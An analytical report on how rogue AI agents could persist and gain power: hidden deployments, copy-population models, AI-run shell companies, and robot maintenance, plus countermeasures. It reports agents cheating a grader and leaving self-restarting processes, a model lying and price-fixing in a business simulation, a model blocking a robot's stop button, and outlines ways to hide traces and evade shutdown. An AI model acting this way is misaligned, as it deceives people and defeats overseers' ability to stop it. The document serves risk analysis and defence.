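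A hidden deployment leaves traces in billing records, cloud logs and network traffic. If anyone investigates, these traces must all fit one innocent explanation. Anthropic's best models were bad at this kind of reasoning. Rein wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for defeating the company's oversight, and the models did little better than chance at telling the two groups apart. The agents METR studied cheated to finish tasks, but it found no case, outside artificial scenarios, of an agent taking an egregious action to gain long-term power.

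METR's reassurance applies only if a company is looking, and OpenAI was not looking in July. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, but Cotra doubts that future agents will be as careless. She thinks the July agents might have monitored the staff's messages and limited their own activity if they had expected humans, rather than an automated grader, to check their work. Outsiders can't test this guess because OpenAI has withdrawn the main model involved.

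Cotra worries more that a hidden group could grow more capable without growing in number. AI companies produce new models every few weeks. The group could send each new model instructions for joining or, with deeper access, tamper with its training data. It might also start copies of public models outside the company to help the agents inside, which would combine the two routes. Slower progress in AI would give people more chances to notice the group, but Cotra does not think it is obvious that they would.

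### How copies multiply or die out

A simple equation shows what decides whether a population of copies lasts. Let N be the number of running copies, g the rate at which each copy starts new ones, and d the rate at which copies are lost. Then

dN/dt = (g − d)N

where the left-hand side is the speed at which N changes. The solution is N(t) = N(0)·e^((g − d)t), so the population grows exponentially if g is larger than d and shrinks exponentially if it is smaller.

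Suppose a million copies are running, every ten copies start about three more each month (g = 0.3), and the average copy lasts two months (d = 0.5). The population then shrinks at a net rate of 0.2 a month and reaches a single copy at t = ln(1,000,000)/0.2, which is about 69 months, or nearly six years. Falling from a million copies to a thousand takes as long as falling from a thousand to one. The next table keeps g at 0.3 and changes only d.

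| Loss rate d (per month) | Average life of a copy | What happens to a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 months | They double about every 7 months |
| 0.3 | 3.3 months | Their number stays the same |
| 0.5 | 2 months | One is left after 69 months |
| 1 | 1 month | One is left after 20 months |
| 3 | 10 days | One is left after 5 months |

These rates are invented, but they show roughly what a response would have to achieve. Removing copies slightly faster than they appear would eventually eliminate them, but the system could go on doing harm for years before then. Preventing every new copy while leaving d at 0.5 would shorten the 69 months to 28. Doubling d instead would shorten it further, and doing both would bring it down to 14.

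On the outside route, g depends on how much copies earn beyond their running costs, how often their attempts to spread succeed, and how many suitable machines they can reach. Inside a company, it depends on their permissions and on how much compute they can divert before anyone questions it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that organisations should cap the number of agents they run and the agents' total spending, which would limit g from the start. Copies disappear when they run out of money, when a provider closes their account, or when the owner of a hijacked machine finds them. Air and colleagues point out that finding copies may be hard because their agents set up each one somewhat differently and moving large models between servers is routine in the AI industry.

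The equation treats g as fixed, but agents that cooperate may spread better when there are more of them. Crawley and Tanaka, of Harvard and NTT Research, model this effect. In each period, the group makes one joint attempt to gain resources, which succeeds with a probability p(N) that rises with the group's size, N. If the attempt succeeds, the group gains κ new members for every existing one. The group also loses a fraction μ of its members each period. On average, it therefore grows only when κ·p(N) is greater than μ. This is the earlier condition, g greater than d, except that g now depends on N.

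In their worked example, a group of AI agents needs a 20% chance of success to keep its numbers steady. A group of 16 has a 10% chance, and each doubling in size reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, so the group reaches 20% at about 463 members. A smaller group shrinks and a larger one keeps growing, even though the individual agents are equally capable. Biologists call this a strong Allee effect, after the ecologist Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer together than alone.

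If real agents behave like this, a company that tests 16 of them and sees no danger has learned little about how 10,000 would behave. OpenAI ran about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem, but Crawley and Tanaka found that its published results for groups on cybersecurity-related tasks stopped at 16. They do not claim that any current group is near such a threshold. The threshold would also help responders, who would not have to find every copy. Once they had reduced the population below it, the number of remaining copies would decline without further effort, provided the copies had not become more capable in the meantime.

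Both models leave out the limited supply of machines, which would eventually slow the growth. They also assume that every copy is equally easy to remove. People would find the poorly hidden copies first, so d would probably fall as the better-hidden ones remained. But copies that share a provider, a payment method or a software flaw could all disappear in one day, as many of the July agents did when their runs ended together. N also excludes dormant copies, so the system could still exist even if N fell to zero.

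### Six months, a year or much longer

The most alarming of the prominent forecasts is the September warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, a window that ends between March and September 2027. The swarm would be as misaligned as the July agents but more capable. It would use a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers that obey one controller) and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The hijacked computers would not have to run the AI model, so a few thousand copies could in principle direct millions of ordinary machines. The shortage of suitable chips is therefore less of an obstacle to this scenario than to mass replication, although the copies in charge would still have to run somewhere.

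Amodei offers this as a worry and gives no calculation. He bases it on the July incident and on his view that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because it now helps build its successors. He leads one of the competing AI companies and was arguing for the whole industry to slow down, which is a reason to examine his forecast carefully, though he also has access to evidence that outsiders lack.

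Cotra's six-month forecast covers only the first step toward a takeover, which is setting up a covert and persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company. She told the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, that if agents can't already do this, they quite likely will be able to within six months unless security improves dramatically. The later steps depend on the hidden group surviving several generations of models, and Cotra is very uncertain about when AI will outperform human experts across the board. Patel wondered whether the July agents might already have been capable of the first step. Hugging Face had found that they left processes on 11 machines. The processes restarted when deleted, so the company had to rebuild a core cluster to get rid of them.

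Bengio and colleagues were more cautious in February 2026, writing that agents reliably failed at longer tasks, that models had shown persistence only in certain laboratory settings, and that a large gap remained between those demonstrations and surviving real attempts at shutdown. The first judgement soon became outdated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) noted that GPT-5 could complete software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time, and that replication was thought to require tasks lasting weeks. By the spring of 2026, METR found agents completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. It found them significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, the skills that survival would require.

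Two later reviews are also cautious. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published the month after the Hugging Face attack, describes the research as evidence about component abilities, not full loss of control. In October, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies on whether they measured what they claimed to and whether the results would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed on it had opposing results. The rating reflects the quality of the evidence, not the probability of autonomous replication, and covers only models available up to mid-2025.

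These findings give sceptics a good argument. In every successful demonstration, researchers supplied something that an escaped system would have to find for itself, such as an undefended target, the right chips or the instruction to replicate. Outside the laboratory, the system would have to complete every stage in sequence, and keep doing so for months while cloud companies, banks and police tried to stop it. Its opponents would also have AI, as Hugging Face did in July. On this view, d would rise sharply as soon as anyone noticed the copies, and even an unnoticed population would shrink if it could not pay its bills.

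The main weakness of the sceptic's case is that the measurements change quickly. Claude's success rate in the Palisade experiment rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, and companies have released newer models since. Uuk and colleagues also observe that researchers could not responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities, so the evidence might look weak until the first real case.

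The evidence supports Cotra's forecast better than Amodei's. A small rogue deployment needs neither income nor new hardware. Months before the July incident, METR judged a minimal one plausible, and the main thing missing was skill at staying hidden. A botnet across the whole internet would have to stay hidden from thousands of separate defenders at once. A large population of copies funded by its own earnings seems further off than either, but would become much more plausible if an agent earned more than the cost of its compute for several months in a row.

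## Could an AI system run companies and direct people through them?

In law, a computer program is property. However capable it is, it can't own anything, hold a bank account, sign a lease or employ a courier. A company can do all of these things because it is a *legal person*, something that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An AI system that decides what a company does can use those powers without any rights of its own.

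*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) illustrates the difference a company makes with the example of a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom. The program could collect the ransom in bitcoin, but it could not rent an office, deal with a legitimate supplier or open a bank account, because it would have no identity. It could invent a human identity, but that would be fraud, which someone might discover at any time, and business partners would eventually expect to meet the person. If the program operated through a company, it could send any employee to meet them.

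Employees and contractors also do work that software can't. One early example in this literature is a network of vending machines whose software hires people to install and restock the machines, checks that they have done it, and then pays them. The forty couriers in the imaginary delivery business work in much the same way, and none of them needs to know whether a person or an AI system is giving the orders.

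### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, first proposed a company without people in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). An LLC, or limited liability company, is a common American type of company whose owners are its *members*. They can organise it almost however they like through a private contract, the *operating agreement*. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

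1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program, and any equipment it needs, to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The first three steps are fairly ordinary, but the fourth is disputed. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) interprets this rule as a default that the operating agreement can change. New York's statute allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides.

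The lawyer Matthew Scherer thinks the company would not survive the founder's departure. His fullest reply is *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). New York defines an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons, so on Scherer's reading it stops being an LLC when the last person leaves. The statutes also assume that members or managers will run the company, and New York's refers to a manager as "him or her", which suggests that legislators had humans in mind. Scherer also objects more broadly that a court would refuse to read a statute in a way that produces an absurd result.

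Bayern replies that a definition can't override a statute's operative provisions, and that New York's statute explicitly covers what happens when a company has no members. The pronouns are weak evidence, since companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. On the charge of absurdity, Bayern asks who would be wronged if a robot's LLC bought a house for $350,000 and the neighbours learned of it eight months later, when the house was worth $390,000. He also asks whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money.

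Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions. The argument about absurdity is less secure, because legislators allowed for empty companies with limited purposes in mind, such as letting a lawyer create a company in advance and keep it ready for a buyer. A judge who dislikes the idea of an empty company trading for twenty years could point to those limited purposes. Bayern himself expected no real answers until such companies exist.

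Scholars also disagree about corporations, the older type of company with shareholders and a board. According to *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, current law requires their managers to be human. LoPucki tested this by registering BA 230 Corporation in Delaware with a certificate stating that an LLC would manage it instead of a board. Delaware granted the charter, but a court might not uphold it.

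The legal dispute may not matter much in practice, because a founder could get around it. One way is to create two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and withdraw from both, so that each still has a member. Another is to pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to vote no every time. The company would then have human members, but they would have no power over it.

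### Whether such companies would spread

LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, accepts that these companies are possible and considers them a threat to humanity. An algorithm can be more ruthless than any human owner, prison cannot deter it, and it can copy itself into as many companies as it can register. A company formed in one place can do business almost anywhere, while the law of its home still governs its internal affairs, so a system needs only one permissive jurisdiction. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90% likely to ban AI-run companies. If a system had a company in each, on average one would survive. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance of at least one surviving would be about 65%.

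Governments also earn money by registering companies. Delaware got 27% of its 2004 budget this way, and LoPucki thinks competition for these fees makes strict rules nearly impossible to pass.

Legal penalties might deter an AI-run company. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel et al., 2026) proposes a new legal form, the A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. The A-corp would own the compute that its AI systems need, so a fine or a seizure would take away resources they use. They would therefore have reason to obey the law and to share control only with systems that have the same goals. This deterrent is plausible for a system that wants to stay in business, but it offers less protection against one that expects to win a fight over the compute or can move to machines the court doesn't know about.

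Legislators have mostly worried about whether AI could become a person. In June 2026, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, in The Regulatory Review, counted at least nine US states with laws or bills that deny AI consciousness, personhood or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had enacted theirs, and Oklahoma's House had passed one by 94 votes to 2. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states and lists Tennessee's law as passed, while the first count lists it as pending. Ohio's bill, *H. B. No. 469*, would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from obtaining legal personhood.

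Banning personhood for AI would not by itself block Bayern's method, because the company is the person and the AI remains its property. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives excludes AI systems from the definition of a person, but it defines an AI's owner as any person, corporation or other legal entity that controls or operates it. Under that wording, a company run by an AI could apparently count as the AI's responsible owner. A more direct rule would require every company to have a living person who can overrule its software.

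Argentina is moving in the opposite direction. In May 2026, President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill to create a category for businesses run by AI (PYMNTS, *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, 2026). The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned against it (Gestión, *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica*, 2026). These "non-human corporations" would still need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability (Stanciuc, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, 2026). Experts quoted by ABC Color feared that the bill would let AI-run companies escape responsibility (*Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, 2026). It had not become law by late September.

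### An owner in name only

An AI system could run a company without these legal workarounds if one person cooperates. The person registers an ordinary company, passes the bank's identity checks and approves whatever the system proposes. In the delivery business, the owner might read and approve three contracts a day in the first month, but by the end of the year be approving three hundred a day without reading any of them. Every signature would be genuine, and the company would look to its bank like any other small firm.

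This arrangement is weaker than a company without members because a sole owner can rewrite the operating agreement or take the profits at any time, which is why Bayern calls it fragile. The owner can also stop the system if they understand what it is doing and want to stop it. They may not want to if it pays them well, and the police may not know to ask them. An AI system could also recruit a different owner for each of several companies, with none of them knowing about the others.

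This seems the more likely route for the next few years. It is legal almost everywhere, it solves the problem of identity checks, and millions of people already have some reason to try it.

### Shops that AI systems have run

Running a business has proved harder than registering one. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office's messaging service. People from Andon Labs restocked the shop and posed as its wholesalers.

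Anthropic reported in *Project Vend* (2025) that Claude's shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. It agreed to a 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers, and it bought metal cubes and sold them at a loss. At one point it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

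In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, it used newer models, gave them better tools for tracking customers and stock, and opened shops in New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic also appointed an AI chief executive to supervise the AI shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Simple procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped more than the chief executive did. The agents still needed people to catch their mistakes, which included a plan to buy onions under a type of contract that US law has banned since 1958. Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded a similar machine to give away most of its stock, including a games console, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

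Andon Labs also uses a simulation, Vending-Bench, that leaves out the pranksters and the physical work. In the first version (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent started with $500, paid $2 a day to keep a vending machine on its site, and had to order stock and set prices over a long period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for one human who tried it once. But in its worst run the model sold almost nothing, and in another it wrongly concluded that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

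A harder version simulates a full year. Andon Labs reported an average final balance of $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and $8,018 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Opus 4.6 set its record partly by being dishonest. It promised refunds that it didn't send, lied to suppliers about competing offers and, in a version with several sellers, fixed prices with the others. It had been instructed only to make money. An AI system trained this way to be good at business might therefore be harder to trust as well as better at paying for its own compute.

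By 2026, AI agents were running physical businesses. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) includes running a café in its list of what they do. Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, where an agent interviewed candidates by phone and hired two people, and a café in Stockholm, where another agent managed the baristas. The Associated Press reported that the café's agent had ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny room, and that most of its starting budget of about $21,000 was gone within weeks. Andon Labs supplied the money and legal identity for both businesses, and formally employed the shop's two workers.

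People accepted jobs from an AI manager and did the work, so giving orders to people was not the obstacle. The agents were poor at judging money matters and resisting persuasion. Newer models have improved at both, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed the money-making test that 80,000 Hours described, which suggests that a dependable profit is still some way off.

People have started routinely letting software spend their money. According to Fortune, OpenAI's Dots became available on December 2, 2026, to subscribers paying $20 a month. These personal agents can send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects. CNA reported in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's competing product, in a month and a half. These agents have identifiable owners who can disconnect them. But as they become common, a bank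 can no longer treat a purchase by software as a warning sign, and an AI-run company will be harder to notice.

### Stopping a system with many companies

Suppose the delivery system's orchestrator now controls sixty companies in eight countries. The companies own one another and pay one another's bills, and the authorities want to stop the orchestrator.

Freezing bank accounts is usually the fastest measure, because a company that can't pay its couriers or its cloud provider will soon stop operating. But a court can freeze only the accounts that investigators have found, and usually needs help from foreign courts to reach money abroad. Once the authorities freeze some accounts, the system can move the rest of its money within a day. LoPucki thinks that tracing money effectively would require automated, real-time cooperation between countries, which would mean changing treaties. No bank can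 freeze cryptocurrency that the system holds directly, but landlords and couriers generally want ordinary money.

Identity checks are meant to prevent such a network from forming. In a test published in 2011 and described by LoPucki, the political scientist J. C. Sharman asked 54 firms in 22 countries to set up a company without certified proof of identity. Of the 45 that gave valid replies, 17 agreed. Sharman obtained a Nevada corporation whose papers did not mention his name, and then an online account for it at one of the five largest American banks, using a scan of a driving licence with an old address.

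In 2021 the US Congress passed a law requiring most small companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?* describes New York's as the only state law with a similar database. The New York law covers only LLCs and uses the federal definition of which companies must report, so the federal exemption may have narrowed it too. Even a perfect register would name the owners without showing which of them had stopped making decisions.

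A state can also revoke a company's registration. In November 2025, a New York judge dissolved an LLC at the attorney general's request and barred it from continuing any fraudulent acts (Wurtzel, Turner and colleagues, 2026, *Limited Liability Company That Listed Unaffiliated Non-Party As Service Agent*). Bayern agrees that the state could do the same to a company without members. But dissolution begins a winding-up period that can last for years, during which the company can still sell assets and go to court. The other fifty-nine companies would carry on, and replacing the lost one might cost as little as $70, or $1,000 for Delaware's one-hour service.

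Personal liability works only on people who have something to lose. LoPucki cites a German rule that makes shareholders pay for the damage if they knowingly, or through gross negligence, let someone who may not serve as a director run the company. Argentina's promoter with unlimited liability would serve a similar purpose. Such rules would deter careful people from lending their names, but would do little about a figurehead who has no assets or lives abroad.

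A court can also appoint a *receiver*, an outsider who takes over a company's property and records from its managers. In a network of shell companies, a receiver would be useful mainly for finding information, since one company's invoices may lead to others. But the receiver would need the company's passwords, and the AI system may be the only one that has them.

Pursuing the sixty companies one at a time would thus be like removing copies more slowly than they multiply. It would be better to look for what the companies share. They may have different names and nationalities but run on the same model, in the same few data centres, from one cloud account. Lawyers could also argue that the companies are really one company. LoPucki notes that a court has grounds to disregard the separation between companies controlled by the same person. Extending this to sixty companies controlled by copies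 of one AI model seems natural, though nobody knows whether a judge would do so. If one did, a single order could cover them all.

### Stopping a company that people need

Suppose instead that there is only one company, but it delivers most of the country's medicines. It would be easy to find the company and identify its owners, so the measures that failed against the shell companies for lack of information would all work. But some would also disrupt the supply of medicines. Freezing the company's accounts would stop deliveries the same day, and revoking its registration would put its contracts with thousands of pharmacies in doubt.

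The threat of liability works better against a large firm, because its directors have reputations and savings to lose. A regulator could order them to remove the AI system from the firm's management and threaten to prosecute them if they refused. But if the system has planned every route and order for five years, the directors may be unable to comply, because they may know no more than the regulator about how to run the firm without it.

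A receiver or similar court-appointed manager is the most promising option, because the role exists to replace the people in charge while the business keeps running. Carillion, a British contractor that cleaned hospitals and served school meals, collapsed in January 2018. A court appointed a public official to liquidate it, and essential services continued while other firms took over the contracts. The National Audit Office estimated the cost to taxpayers at £148 million.

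But Carillion still had its cleaners and cooks, and the people who scheduled them. At the delivery company, the couriers would turn up for work, but the schedulers, buyers and accountants would be instances of the system the court wanted to remove. The receiver would have to find several hundred experienced people, install a different AI model untested on this business, or leave the old system running under supervision for weeks. An adversarial system could use those weeks to move money and copies of itself elsewhere.

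A government could prepare for this. Since the financial crisis of 2008, American regulators have required the largest banks to file plans for their own orderly closure. A similar rule could require AI-run firms that provide essential services to keep records people can read, passwords a court can obtain, and enough trained staff to run a reduced service. Firms would also have to practise the handover, perhaps by disconnecting the AI system for one day a year. That would be expensive, and firms would have an incentive to employ fewer people than their plans claimed.

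## Could an AI system do without people by using robots?

An AI system that runs companies can pay people to do what it can't, but those people can stop working. If robots could take their place, a strike or mass resignation would no longer stop the system. This matters most for the work that keeps the system's hardware running.

### What the machines need from people

Chips fail often. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta described 54 days of training a model on 16,384 chips. Training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times, about once every three hours, and faulty chips or their memory caused 220 of those interruptions. If each of the 220 faults had ruined a chip, about 9% of the chips would fail in a year. At that rate, a data centre that nobody repaired would still have about half its chips working after seven years. Software can also work around broken chips, as Meta's did on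 all but three occasions.

The power and cooling for the chips would fail much sooner. Cooling pumps wear out, storms bring down power lines, and a data centre's backup generators usually have only a day or two of fuel on site. Coal plants need regular deliveries, and nuclear reactors need new fuel every 18 to 24 months. Solar panels and batteries need the least attention, but someone still has to replace failed parts.

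Chip factories depend on people most of all. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, employs more than 80,000 people. Its most advanced machines for printing circuits contain about 100,000 parts each and come only from ASML, a Dutch company that keeps engineers at customers' factories to maintain them.

A system that killed these people or drove them away would therefore destroy its own support. A misaligned system that could plan ahead would have good reason to keep them at work by paying, deceiving or threatening them. This dependence makes an open attack less likely, but it protects much less against a gradual loss of control, in which technicians keep doing their jobs without knowing whose orders they follow. It also offers little protection against a system that doesn't plan that far ahead. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were trying to pass a test, and agents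 with a similarly narrow aim might damage a power grid even though they run on it.

The system would not have to replace the chipmaker TSMC immediately, because chips can last for years. It might keep one site going with a solar farm, a warehouse of spare parts and a few hundred robots that could change a server, mend a pump and clean the panels. That is a much smaller task than running an industrial economy, and it depends more on the robots' skill than on their number.

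### Five million arms and about 54,000 humanoids

In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics counted 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects them to install 655,000 in 2026. Most industrial robots are arms fixed to the floor that repeat a movement someone has programmed, such as welding a car body, so they can't go to a broken pump to repair it.

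Humanoid robots have two arms and usually two legs, so they can in principle use tools and buildings designed for people. They are much rarer, and estimates of their number vary. For 2025, Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installations (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*), while Omdia, another research firm, counted just over 13,000 (Fortune, 2026). The estimates for the first half of 2026 differ more. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one estimate of 19,100 worldwide, another of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000.

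Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reported in December that Counterpoint's figure for the first nine months of 2026 was more than 38,000 humanoid robots. Adding Counterpoint's 2025 figure gives a total of about 54,000 in under two years.

Few humanoid robots do the kind of work a rogue AI system would need. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, together roughly 4,000 machines. According to Eastmoney, most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places. The IFR points out that a humanoid would have to meet industrial standards for speed, energy use and maintenance costs to be worth using in a factory.

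### A slow planner and a fast controller

Suppose the imaginary delivery business buys a humanoid robot and tells it to put a parcel on a shelf. The robot has to solve two problems at very different speeds. The first is to work out from the camera images which object is the parcel, where the shelf is and what to do first. A general AI model can do this, and it doesn't matter much if it takes a few seconds. The second is to move dozens of joints so that the hand reaches the right place without the robot falling over. This requires corrections many times a second, so a small, fast program called a *motor controller* usually does it.

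Williams (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* how language models have taken over more of the work of controlling robots. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model only to break a job into steps, such as "obtain a rag", and other software had to turn each step into movement. The following year, Google trained a model on 130,000 robot demonstrations to take in an instruction and a camera image and produce the numbers for the gripper's next position. Researchers call this a *vision-language-action model*. Lee (2026) compares the model's effect on robotics to GPT-3's effect on language in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. But the largest version could give only one to three commands a second.

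GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, could choose a robot's movements without a specialised robotics model. It used images to specify where the gripper should go, and ordinary software calculated the joint angles. But it could not replace the fast controller. When someone had it steer a four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, the robot lasted five seconds, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

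General models have also become good at the programming that robots need. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to a robot dog by itself. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) found that Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at every task the participants had completed the year before. The participants were Anthropic employees with no expertise in robotics, so this doesn't show that Claude is better than a robotics engineer, but it suggests that a rogue system could start using an unfamiliar robot without hiring an engineer.

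### What the best systems can and can't do

AI models can get a robot to walk fairly reliably, but they still struggle to handle awkward objects. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave general models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only its notes and code from practice. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts over ten tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, and GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart on a conveyor in all ten attempts. But across all the models, only five dishes were put in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

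Real robots show a similar pattern. In September, GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20, as 机器之心 reported. Changing a server takes much the same skill as fitting the puzzle piece, but a server has cables attached and is far more expensive. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time on 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, compared with 19.6% for its predecessor, according to results from a company called XDOF in 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It was also the first model to unfold a T-shirt in this test, after earlier models had failed 143 times.

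The speed at which robots are improving is more worrying than their current ability. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracked five sets of robot tasks and found that the best system could complete 43% of the tasks at least 80% of the time, up from 25% three months earlier. The previous rise, from 17% to 25%, had taken a year. Performance on precision tasks did not measurably improve in the year to August, but then improved sharply. If this pace holds, within a year the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots. However, three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from excitement about robots. It also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks in the real-robot tests remain unsolved.

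An 80% success rate is also a low standard for robots working without people. When a robot in a laboratory drops something, a researcher picks it up and resets the scene. In an unattended data centre, another robot would have to detect the mistake and repair the damage, and it too would fail some of the time. None of these tests measured whether robots can keep a building running for a month.

### How soon could robots build robots?

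An AI system could outlast its first few hundred robots only if they built their own replacements. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects industry to grow in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which might multiply physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. The last stage is nanotechnology, with molecular-scale machines that could copy themselves in days or weeks.

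For the second stage, Forethought estimates that the robots and factories could reproduce themselves about once a year using today's physical technology, provided AI did all the necessary thinking. This one-year figure is a *doubling time*. If N(0) is the number of robots at the start and T is the doubling time, the number after a time t is

N(t) = N(0)·2^(t/T)

The number of humanoids would have to double ten times to grow from the 54,000 of 2025 and 2026 to about 55 million, because ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. The next table shows the effect of changing T.

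| Doubling time | Basis | Time from 54,000 robots to 55 million |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | Growth of the world's industrial robots in 2025 | 80 years |
| 1 year | Forethought's estimate for fully autonomous factories | 10 years |
| 3 months | An invented, faster case | 2½ years |

Shipments of humanoid robots nearly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, doubling about every six months. People built those robots, so this rate shows how fast factories with human workers can expand from a small base, and it does not belong in the table. Tesla and Figure, two American manufacturers, plan production lines on which robots help, according to Counterpoint Research. But helping on an assembly line is only a small part of reproducing the line.

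The work that robots can't do would severely limit growth. Suppose robots did 90% of the labour in making a robot, from the mine to the final inspection. The same human workforce could then make ten times as many robots, but production would stop growing there unless more people joined. At 99%, the limit would be a hundred times as many. The growth in the table would continue without people only if robots did all the work.

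Some of that last 1% lies in the supply chain. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, had built 20,000 by September 2026. It told Global Times (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026) that supply chains, quality control and long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges" from building a prototype. A single missing part can stop production. Most robot motors contain magnets made with rare-earth metals, whose supply China dominates, and Elon Musk said in April 2025 that Chinese export controls had affected production of Tesla's humanoid. An AI system might design around a shortage or stockpile parts, but it would have to do this for thousands of components, some of which only one factory makes.

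Robots also wear out, and nobody yet knows how long a humanoid would last in a mine. The earlier equation for copies of an AI model, dN/dt = (g − d)N, also applies to robots, where g is the rate at which each robot builds others and d is the rate at which robots break beyond repair. A doubling time of one year with no losses means g = ln 2, or about 0.69 a year. If robots last 12 years on average, d is 0.08 and the doubling time rises to about 14 months. If they last two years, d is 0.5 and the doubling time is 3.6 years. If they last less than about 17 months, their number shrinks.

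These are strong objections to the idea that a robot economy could exist in the next few years. They are weaker against the single site with its warehouse of spare parts, which needs no mine or chip factory until the parts run out. If robots' dexterity keeps improving as fast as it did in the autumn, an AI system could plausibly do its own basic maintenance years before robots could replace the industries that supply it.

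### Stopping one robot

The oldest way to stop a robot is a red emergency stop button. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires that the stop override all the machine's other functions. The machine must stay stopped until a person resets the device by hand, and the reset itself must not restart the machine. A related standard, IEC 60204-1, permits two methods: cutting power to the motors at once, or braking under control and then cutting the power. Most importantly, the button acts on the power supply without going through the AI model. A button that only sends a request to software is less reliable, because a model controlling a robot dog in a Palisade Research experiment sometimes prevented such a button from working.

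Humanoids don't fit these rules well. A robot arm fixed to the floor is usually safest without power, but a standing humanoid falls over when it loses power and may land on the person who pressed the stop button. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must balance to stay upright.

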